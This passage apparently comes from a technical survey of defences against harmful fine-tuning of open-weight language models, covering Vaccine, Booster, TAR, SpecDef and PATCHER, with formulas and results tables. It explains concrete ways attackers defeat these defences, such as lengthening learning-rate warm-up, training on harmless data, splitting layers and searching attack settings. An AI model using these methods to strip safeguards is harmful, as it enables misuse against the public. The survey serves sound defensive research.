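The algebra behind drift is simple. If part of an attention layer computes $Wx$ and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to the weights, the new output is

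$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x,$$

and the drift is $\Delta W x$. But almost any weight change produces some drift, whether or not the data is harmful. The researchers also found that models with no safety training drifted more when more of the data was harmful, although less than the aligned models did. Those models had no safe behaviour to forget, so drift may simply accompany learning to write harmful answers.

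### The worst shift of a given size

Vaccine looks for weights $w$ that keep the alignment loss low even under the most damaging shift of limited size:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\ w, \epsilon).$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is its safe answer, and $\epsilon$ contains one shift $\epsilon_l$ for the hidden state at each layer $l$. The limit $\rho$ applies to all the shifts together.

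Finding the exact worst shift at every step would take too long. For small shifts, though, the loss changes by about $\sum_l \epsilon_l \cdot g_l$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at layer $l$. This sum is largest when the shifts point along the gradients, which gives

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2}}.$$

One training step then works as follows.

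1. The model processes a batch of safety examples, and a backward pass computes the gradient $g_l$ at every layer.
2. The algorithm scales these gradients to a combined length of $\rho$.
3. The model processes the same batch again, with each layer's shift added to its output.
4. A second backward pass computes the gradient for the weights, and the optimiser updates them.

Suppose a model has two layers with two-dimensional hidden states, and the gradients are (2, 1) and (0, 2). Their combined length is $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 0 + 4} = 3$. With $\rho = 0.6$, the algorithm multiplies both by 0.2, so the shifts are (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.4). Under the approximation, the loss rises by $0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.8$. The algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss at this shifted point. A shift of the same size at right angles to the gradients would barely change the loss, so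 the model would learn little from it.

Huang and colleagues confirmed that the direction of the shift matters by replacing the worst-case shift with random noise. With their strongest worst-case shift, 44.2% of answers were harmful and accuracy on the customer's task was 89.0%. Random noise strong enough to lower harmful answers to 37.2% also reduced accuracy to 56.4%, which is little better than guessing because the task has only two possible answers. Even stronger noise cut harmful answers to 16.6% but pushed accuracy below chance, so this is another case where a model scored well on safety because it was broken.

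The training covers only shifts up to size $\rho$, and only on the safety examples. It does not limit how far a customer's data can later move the hidden states.

### Results by harmful share

In the main experiment, the customer's task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, using the SST-2 dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, then gave it 500 new harmful requests and had a moderation model classify the answers.

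| Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers, ordinary alignment | Harmful answers, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary alignment | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

The gap is widest when 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, where Vaccine's rate of harmful answers is 9.8 percentage points lower. At 20%, the gap is 3.4 points, or 17 answers out of 500. Huang and colleagues reply that a provider's ordinary screening would more easily catch data with a high proportion of harmful examples.

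In the first row, where the training data contained nothing harmful, nearly half the ordinary model's answers were still harmful, so its alignment was already weak. Vaccine's score was 6.2 points lower in that row, and this part of its advantage does not come from resisting harmful data. Measured from the first row, Vaccine's score rose by only 0.4 points at a 5% share of harmful data, compared with 4.0 for ordinary alignment. At 20%, it had risen by 14.2 points, compared with 11.4. Vaccine therefore seems to resist small amounts of harmful data but not larger amounts.

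Its benefit also varied with the customer's task. It reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to 54.0% after fine-tuning on general instructions from AlpacaEval, but only from 68.4% to 65.0% after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

A later test in *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) again used SST-2 as the task but started from a much safer model, Llama-2-7B aligned with a different version of the safety data.

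| Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers, ordinary alignment | Harmful answers, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% |

This is better evidence for Vaccine, because the two models start out equal and differ only once harmful data is added. The gap grows to 26 points when 20% of the data is harmful, a share at which the original experiment found almost no gap. But at that share the Vaccine model still answered almost half the requests harmfully. Its average task accuracy was also about 3 points lower than with ordinary alignment. The test wasn't fully independent, since Vaccine's first author also worked on it.

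### Time and memory

Vaccine takes about twice as long as ordinary alignment because each training step processes the batch twice. On Llama-2-7B, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37, while memory use rose only from 38.45 to 38.57 GB. RepNoise needs far more memory, using 76.0 GB on the older OPT-13B model, compared with 48.9 GB for Vaccine and 48.8 GB for ordinary alignment.

A faster version of Vaccine computes the worst-case shift only periodically. When it did so once every 100 steps, training took 2% longer than ordinary alignment, and 51.0% of answers were harmful, compared with 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for ordinary alignment.

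The result for applying the shift at one step in every 10,000 is harder to believe. The stated settings (2,000 examples, batches of 5 and 50 passes) imply 20,000 steps, so the algorithm would have applied the shift about twice. Yet harmful answers fell to 53.2%, giving two thirds of Vaccine's full benefit. Perhaps the code kept applying the old shift between searches, which the published pseudocode doesn't do, or perhaps results vary by several points from run to run. If results vary that much, many of the differences in the first results table are uncertain too.

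### T-Vaccine: shifting only some layers

Liu and colleagues varied how many of Llama-2-7B's layers received shifts, starting from the first. Shifting about the first 20 layers worked best, leaving 14.6% of answers harmful, compared with 23.75% when they shifted all 32.

Their method, Targeted Vaccine or T-Vaccine, chooses layers by how strongly they affect the loss on harmful answers. If $s_l$ is the length of that loss's gradient at layer $l$, the algorithm picks the layer with probability

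$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

At each step, the algorithm randomly draws a few layers, usually eight, applies Vaccine's shift to them and freezes the rest. It recomputes each layer's probability of being drawn from time to time. It rarely picks the last ten layers because their gradients were small.

Freezing most layers reduced memory use from 34.25 to 23.45 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. Models trained with T-Vaccine also gave fewer harmful answers than those trained with Vaccine in Liu and colleagues' tests. However, T-Vaccine changes both which layers receive a shift and which layers are trained, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Unlike Vaccine, it also needs harmful answers to choose the layers, and the main experiments used 200.

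T-Vaccine perturbs the last layers less and concentrates its shifts lower down, where more of the damage may happen when an attacker can train every layer. In the freezing experiments, Lee and colleagues' attacks removed refusal by training only the upper layers, but the lower layers were frozen, so those attacks could not change them.

### Booster: slowing the fall in harmful loss

Three of Vaccine's developers, including its first author, also worked on *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a defence that explains the attack differently. *Booster* attributes it to harmful perturbation, meaning a training step that changes the *weights* in a way that makes harmful answers more likely. According to *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), Vaccine's account is that drift makes the model forget its safety training, while Booster's is that falling loss on harmful data "activates" harmful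 knowledge.

Booster simulates one step of the attack during the alignment stage and penalises how much that step achieves. If $f(w)$ is the loss on safe answers and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful ones, it minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The second term in the brackets is the harmful loss after a step of length $\alpha$. If the harmful loss is 4.0 and the simulated step would lower it to 3.0, the penalty is $1.0\lambda$. If training reaches weights where the harmful loss is still 4.0 but a step of the same length lowers it only to 3.8, the penalty drops to $0.2\lambda$, so training can reduce the penalty without raising the harmful loss.

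Each training step needs three gradients: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers, and one on harmful answers again after the simulated step. To save compute, the algorithm treats a second-order term as constant and combines the three gradients.

For small $\alpha$, the bracket is roughly $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster pushes the model towards places where the harmful loss is nearly flat. This is the opposite of the RepNoise theorem's argument that large gradients make a model resistant. The flatness is also local, because Booster simulates only one gradient step and an attacker can take thousands.

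The evidence that harmful perturbation is the cause is thin. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on purely harmful data lowers the harmful loss and makes answers more harmful, while fine-tuning on SST-2 does neither. But training is expected to lower the loss on the data it uses. The loss also fell on harmful examples the model hadn't seen, which is more informative and fits the earlier evidence that the model could already write such answers.

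### Combining both: safer content or explicit refusals

Vaccine shifts hidden states and Booster shifts weights, so a developer can use both in one training step. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a method called VaccineBooster, which adds Booster's correction to the weight gradient that Vaccine computes under shifted hidden states. Each step takes about four passes.

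The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned each resulting model on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, every model refused all ten test requests. Afterwards, the researchers counted refusals and sent each answer to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. The table gives the average of each answer's highest score, so lower is safer.

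| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
| Both, first run | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| Both, second run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |

The hybrid produced the safest content, but in its first run it gave the fewest refusals, while Booster on its own kept the most. Akram and colleagues suggest that shifting hidden states mainly makes the content safer, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves explicit refusals. If so, a provider would have to decide whether safer content or explicit refusals matter more. Lee and colleagues' partly frozen models also often gave harmless answers without refusing.

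But the evidence that the two components have these separate effects is weak. Vaccine alone had the worst moderation score, though it should have scored well if shifted hidden states made the content safer on their own. The supporting evidence comes from varying the size of the shift in the hybrid, where the largest shift lowered the score to 0.221. Strengthening Booster's penalty also lowered it, to 0.283, without preserving more refusals.

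Ten requests and one run per setting are too few to settle the matter. Akram and colleagues calculate that the difference between five refusals and two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.35), and their two runs of the same hybrid differed by two refusals. They describe the trade-off as only an observed pattern. They also didn't test a model with ordinary alignment, so the results don't show how much any of the defences helped.

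Their version of Vaccine also differs from the original because it scales each layer's shift to length $\rho$ separately, while the original limits the combined length. Across 32 layers, the combined shift is $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, times as large for the same $\rho$.

### Whether drift causes the damage

The stress test by Lu and colleagues counts against Vaccine's premise because answers became far more harmful while drift hardly changed. They also found that harmless training moved the hidden states further than this attack did, yet left the model safe. The amount of drift is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a model has become harmful.

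This is strong evidence that the total amount of drift isn't the cause, but weaker evidence against Vaccine's method. A small shift in a direction that controls refusal could do more damage than a large one elsewhere, and total drift doesn't measure direction. Vaccine does account for direction, because it trains the model against the shift that raises the alignment loss most.

The alignment loss is a doubtful guide as well. The next table shows Vaccine's own results for different limits on the shift.

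| Limit on the shift ($\rho$) | Alignment loss after fine-tuning | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.0065 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 0.0071 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

Between $\rho = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, the alignment loss fell by three quarters, but harmful answers fell by only 2.4 points. Between $\rho = 2$ and $\rho = 10$, the loss rose while harmful answers kept falling. The two measures probably diverge because the loss is computed only on the safety examples, which the model was trained on 50 times. A model can reproduce those answers and still respond harmfully to new requests. So even if drift causes the loss to rise, this explains only part of why the model becomes harmful.

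Vaccine did badly against stronger attacks. Rosati and colleagues included it in their RepNoise comparison, where higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Attack | No defence | Vaccine, $\rho = 1$ | Vaccine, $\rho = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 examples, 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 examples, 6×10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 examples, 6×10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
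| 1,000 examples, 8×10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 examples, 8×10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Vaccine reduced the damage from the weakest attack but made no real difference to the others. It didn't help against training on toxic text either. These tests were harsher than the conditions Vaccine was built for, because the data contained no ordinary examples and the learning rates were three to eight times as high as in its own experiments. They still show what to expect if a developer relied on Vaccine to protect open weights, since the attacker would then choose both the data and the learning rate.

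Vaccine also gave limited protection in Lu and colleagues' main experiment, which is closer to the method's intended use. It lowered the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 62.5%, but average task performance also fell, from 78.1% to 73.3%.

None of these experiments shows how training with Vaccine affects a model's harmfulness representation. Huang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of safety examples and saw them move less than with ordinary alignment, but they didn't train a harmfulness probe. Rosati and colleagues trained probes, but not on their Vaccine models. The drift measurements use only harmful requests with safe answers, so they don't measure how far those examples remain from harmless requests.

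A frozen probe could test the premise more directly. Researchers would train one probe on a model aligned with Vaccine and another on a model with ordinary alignment, then apply the same attack to both models. If Vaccine works by keeping hidden states in place, its probe's original threshold should stay more accurate than the other's. If it works by training later layers to tolerate shifts, the threshold could become just as inaccurate while the model still gives safe answers.

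## How well defences hold when the attack changes

Vaccine reduced the damage from a weak attack but failed against stronger ones, and RepNoise failed when the attacker switched datasets or raised the learning rate. Anyone who has a model's weights can make such changes, so a fair test has to search for the attack that works best against each defence. It also needs a rule for deciding whether an attack has failed.

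### What counts as a failed attack

Harmful fine-tuning can fail because it needs more training steps or data than the attacker has available, because the resulting model complies with harmful requests but can't give useful answers to them, or because the training ruins the model altogether. A defence can cause one of these failures without causing the others.

Suppose an attacker can afford 1,000 training steps and tries two learning rates on the same defended model. The numbers are invented.

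| Measure | Before the attack | High rate, 300 steps | Low rate, 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2% | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful answers that would work | 0% | 3% | 70% |
| Knowledge test (guessing gives 25%) | 60% | 27% | 58% |

The high-rate attack removes refusal well within the budget, so the defence fails if refusals are the only measure. But the attacked model barely beats guessing on the knowledge test and almost none of its harmful answers work, so the defence holds if the attacker needs a usable model. The low-rate attack beats the defence by either standard. An attacker who ruins one copy of the model still has the original download and can start again with gentler settings.

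Published tests differ in which attacks they consider and what they count as success. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, require a model to stay safe under a broad range of strong attacks within a limited budget, such as 500 steps. They exclude attackers who could afford a large share of the original training cost, since these could train their own model without safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count a collapsed model as a success for the defence. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests more often and keeps most of its general abilities.

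In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers state the limits of their claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would name the attacker's methods and budget.

### Simulated attacks and self-degrading models

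Tamirisa and colleagues' defence, TAR (tampering attack resistance), trains a model against simulated attacks. Booster simulates a single training step, but TAR simulates many:

1. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data.
2. It measures how well the attacked copy handles the harmful material.
3. It changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.
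4. It also trains on harmless text to preserve the model's other abilities.

In symbols, TAR minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy is safe. To find out exactly how a change to $\theta$ affects the outcome, TAR would have to differentiate through every step of the attack. Instead, it treats the attack's total weight change as fixed, computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

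The defence's success depended on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the simulated attacker's ordinary loss, that loss rose sharply for a few attack steps and then fell. They got better results by making the attacked copy's predictions for hazardous text as uncertain as possible, which eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

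TAR also acts on hidden states. To suppress knowledge about weapons, the developer first pushes the hidden states of hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The loss term for harmless text then includes a penalty for changing that text's hidden states.

SDD (self-degraded defence) and SEAM aim to ruin the attacked model. The developer trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its general abilities. One way to do this is through the gradients. If $g_{\text{harmful}}$ and $g_{\text{harmless}}$ are the gradients of the losses on harmful and harmless text, an attack step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by roughly

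$$-\eta\; g_{\text{harmful}} \cdot g_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose the developer makes the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is −0.8, so an attack step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the harmless loss by 0.08. An attacker could respond by mixing harmless examples into the data, so that training keeps both losses down.

### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the developers' own attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models. For RepNoise, they kept the same code, data and settings but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times.

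The original RepNoise scores fell within the range of the new results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as an attack on the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat. Rosati and colleagues had found that RepNoise's effectiveness depends on the random seed used to train the defence. The new runs show that it also depends on the attacker's seed, which the developer can't choose.

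If a single run breaks a defence with probability 0.4, the chance that at least one of five independent runs breaks it is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. A defence that usually works can therefore fail against an attacker who repeats the attempt.

TAR also did worse in repeated runs than in its original evaluation. The released model scored about 25% on the biology questions in WMDP, no better than guessing. In the original evaluation, two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated runs, each of the three attacks raised it above 60% at least once, close to the score of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

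Qi, Wei and colleagues then changed the attacks slightly.

| Change | Effect on RepNoise | Effect on TAR |
|---|---|---|
| A widely used training library instead of the developers' own code | Model became as vulnerable as the undefended one | Attacks became more reliable |
| Harmless training data | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Data that TAR was meant to preserve largely restored the biology score |

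TAR also failed when Qi, Wei and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule. In some attacks, the TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the resulting weight changes seem to have wrecked the model. Some of TAR's protection apparently came from this damage. When they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then let it decline, the early updates stayed small and the attack recovered most of the biology score every time. A longer warm-up is an ordinary way to stabilise training, so an attacker could find it without studying TAR.

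The harmless-data results are the strongest evidence against the claim that these defences remove information, because training on ordinary questions and answers couldn't restore information that had been removed. The RepNoise results measure how harmful the answers were but not whether the instructions would work, so RepNoise might still have destroyed some detail.

Researchers can also miss surviving knowledge because of how they ask the questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues put the WMDP questions to an earlier TAR model in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its full answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. The model's score rose from near chance to above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version of TAR fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

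The TAR paper reported good average results against 28 attacks. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An average over such similar attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only the setting that works best. In the paper's own tests, a LoRA attack largely broke the defence.

### TamperBench: searching for the best attack

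In TamperBench, from February 2026, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on each model. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, including examples in other languages and examples combined with jailbreak prompts. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal representations while it was answering.

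They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which also accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. From each search they kept the most harmful model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10%. Without this limit, they could have selected a broken model. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for instance, had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

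The main comparison covered 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and each model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended and released. TAR did best among them, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

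Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences themselves, applying each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with the settings recommended in the original papers. The defences were Booster, T-Vaccine, TAR, SDD, CTRL, RSN-Tune and CRL, which extends circuit breakers.

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | General ability before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Booster cost Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.14 on MMLU-Pro |
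| CTRL, T-Vaccine | At least 0.70 | MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two | The separately released TAR model scored 0.18 |

None of the defences held. The results for CTRL and T-Vaccine are harder to interpret than they look in the table, because the Llama models with these defences had lost nearly all their measured knowledge before the attack. The 10% limit seems to apply to the defended model's own score, so it wouldn't exclude a model that was already broken. A StrongREJECT score of 0.70 from such a model may therefore greatly overstate how much it would help an attacker, though a developer wouldn't want to release it.

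Booster and TAR did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with only 2% of the data harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned the defence settings against this attack. With those settings, Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full LoRA attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

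TamperBench didn't test RepNoise or the original Vaccine, and it mostly covers small models. In a preliminary test on larger undefended models, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds to the evidence that unsophisticated attackers can defeat these defences.

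### The limits of slowing an attack

These tests can't rule out a better defence of the same kind. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ask whether any defence that works by slowing training could be secure.

The speed of training depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c\,x^2 + y^2),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two weights. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta c$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. If $c = 10{,}000$, any learning rate above 0.0002 makes $x$ overshoot further with each step. At a safe rate of 0.0001, $y$ covers only 0.01% of its remaining distance per step. One very steep direction therefore slows learning in all the others.

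A developer can create steep directions without changing what the model does. Imagine a layer that multiplies its input by 2. The developer replaces it with two layers that multiply by 20,000 and by 0.0001. The output is the same, but adding just 0.0001 to the smaller number now doubles it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does this to matrices. It writes a weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which measure how much $W$ stretches its inputs in different directions. It multiplies the largest of these by a factor $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$ and adds a layer that cancels the change:

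$$W = \left(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\right)\left(U\tilde\Sigma V^\top\right).$$

They prove that large singular values in the weights can force the loss to have high curvature, provided the matrices involved line up well enough. In experiments, they attacked Llama-3.1-8B with harmful data from BeaverTails. Each cell gives the average number of steps until the harmfulness score passed 0.6 or the model broke down, with the average final score in brackets.

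| Learning rate | No defence | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 (0.62) | 33 (0.67) | 10 (0.04) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 (0.65) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.03) |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 40 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) | 10 (0.03) |

With the largest multiplier, every attacked model broke down almost at once. With the smaller multiplier, at least one of the three runs broke down at each learning rate, but at the lowest rate the multiplier appears to have made the attack much faster. The researchers explain that larger gradients can speed up training as long as the steps don't cause a breakdown. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition that RepNoise's developers set for a good defence.

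The main result is that an attacker who understands SpecDef, which splits one layer into two, can counter it by splitting the layer further. If the largest singular value is $M$, replacing each layer with $k$ layers can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$. For $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 3$, the largest singular value in each new layer can be as low as 100. The attacker's work grows in proportion to $k$, but the defender has to multiply $M$ by another 100 to force the attacker to add one more layer.

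When the researchers defended one layer with $\alpha = 10^6$, the attack failed with one extra layer but succeeded in about 100 steps with two. Undoing a defence that covered every layer took more resources. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker needed a model about 4 times as large for $\alpha = 10^5$ and 10 times as large for $\alpha = 10^7$. The largest attack used only 9.3 GB of graphics memory.

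The theorem assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that its non-linear parts can't amplify signals or their rates of change much. Under these assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged, and an attacker can reverse that change. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the attack applies to any method that tries to maximise training time on unsafe data. This goes further than the theorem, because a defence might also slow training by starting it far from a harmful solution or near a poor solution where training gets stuck. They reject these options using earlier theory and experiments, which is reasonable but isn't part of the proof.

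The theorem doesn't neatly cover RepNoise or Vaccine. It applies to changes that leave the model's outputs almost the same, whereas RepNoise deliberately changes the model's predictions for harmful text. If RepNoise really removed information, splitting layers wouldn't bring it back. Vaccine is designed to preserve safe answers when hidden states shift, and its loss has no term for slowing harmful learning. The evidence against both methods therefore comes from experiments. However, if RepNoise works mainly by giving the attacker a bad starting point, it has the same general weakness, because an attacker who trains the model differently may get around it.

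Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that high curvature doesn't guarantee slow training, even without a clever attacker. In the earlier example with $c = 10{,}000$, an attack that starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.0001 reaches the minimum in one step. It is slow only if it must move along $y$, where the gradient is small. The researchers' defence, BECON, therefore tries to make the harmful loss both unevenly curved and locally flat. They report good resistance to harmful fine-tuning, but their theory covers plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. Attackers usually use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size, so small gradients alone may not slow them much.

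### Training against longer attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, from June 2026, reports more progress with a method called PATCHER. Earlier defences usually simulated attacks much shorter than real ones. TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the defended model, so longer attacks quickly require too much compute. PATCHER instead runs one long attack and reuses the result.

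In the main experiments, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps. The difference between the attacked and original weights is the attack vector $\delta$. Over the next 1,000 training steps, PATCHER minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack's changes added to its weights. PATCHER then simulates a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Vaccine also trains a model under shifts, but it shifts hidden states by a limited amount, while PATCHER uses the full weight change from a simulated attack.

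The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B by training all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the average attack success rate on AdvBench over five random seeds, for three sources of harmful data.

| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
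| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER reduced the success rate of the BeaverTails attack by about two thirds compared with ordinary safety training. It also did well on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset its simulated attacks hadn't used. Accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning stayed about the same. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which was slightly less than TAR and much less than Booster.

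Longer simulated attacks seem to explain at least part of the gain. PATCHER gave little protection with only 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and then levelled off. Updating the attack vector every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 also helped, reducing the attack success rate to 8.8%.

The protection was much weaker against Toxic-DPO data, where the attacked model still answered 71.4% of harmful requests. It also weakened as the attacker used more data. In the main comparison, the simulated and real attacks had the same learning rate and batch size, which favours the defence. Independent researchers would need to repeat the test with a search over attack settings like TamperBench's, since RepNoise and TAR also looked strong in their developers' own evaluations. TAR's poor scores here are partly due to the task, because its developers had reported only marginal benefits for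 refusal.

PATCHER's results are consistent with the theorem about slowing training. PATCHER trains the model to keep giving safe answers after a limited attack, and its tests used attacks that didn't try to undo the defence in the way the theorem describes. Training against long attacks might still make harmful fine-tuning harder for attackers with little skill or money.

### What providers can do and publishers of weights can't

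A company that runs a fine-tuning service doesn't need its model to withstand every possible attack, because it can screen the data, limit the learning rate and the number of steps, test the resulting model, and filter requests and answers once the model is in use. A customer who repeats an attack with different settings also pays for each run and leaves a record. Under these limits, a defence that resists 64 steps of training with 2% harmful data could be quite useful, even though it fails against a full attack.

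A publisher of open weights has none of these options after release. It can't even filter the model's inputs and outputs, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains. An attacker can try 40 settings in private and keep the best result, as TamperBench does, or wait for someone to find a better attack. The publisher therefore has to judge before release how much harm the model could do without its safeguards.
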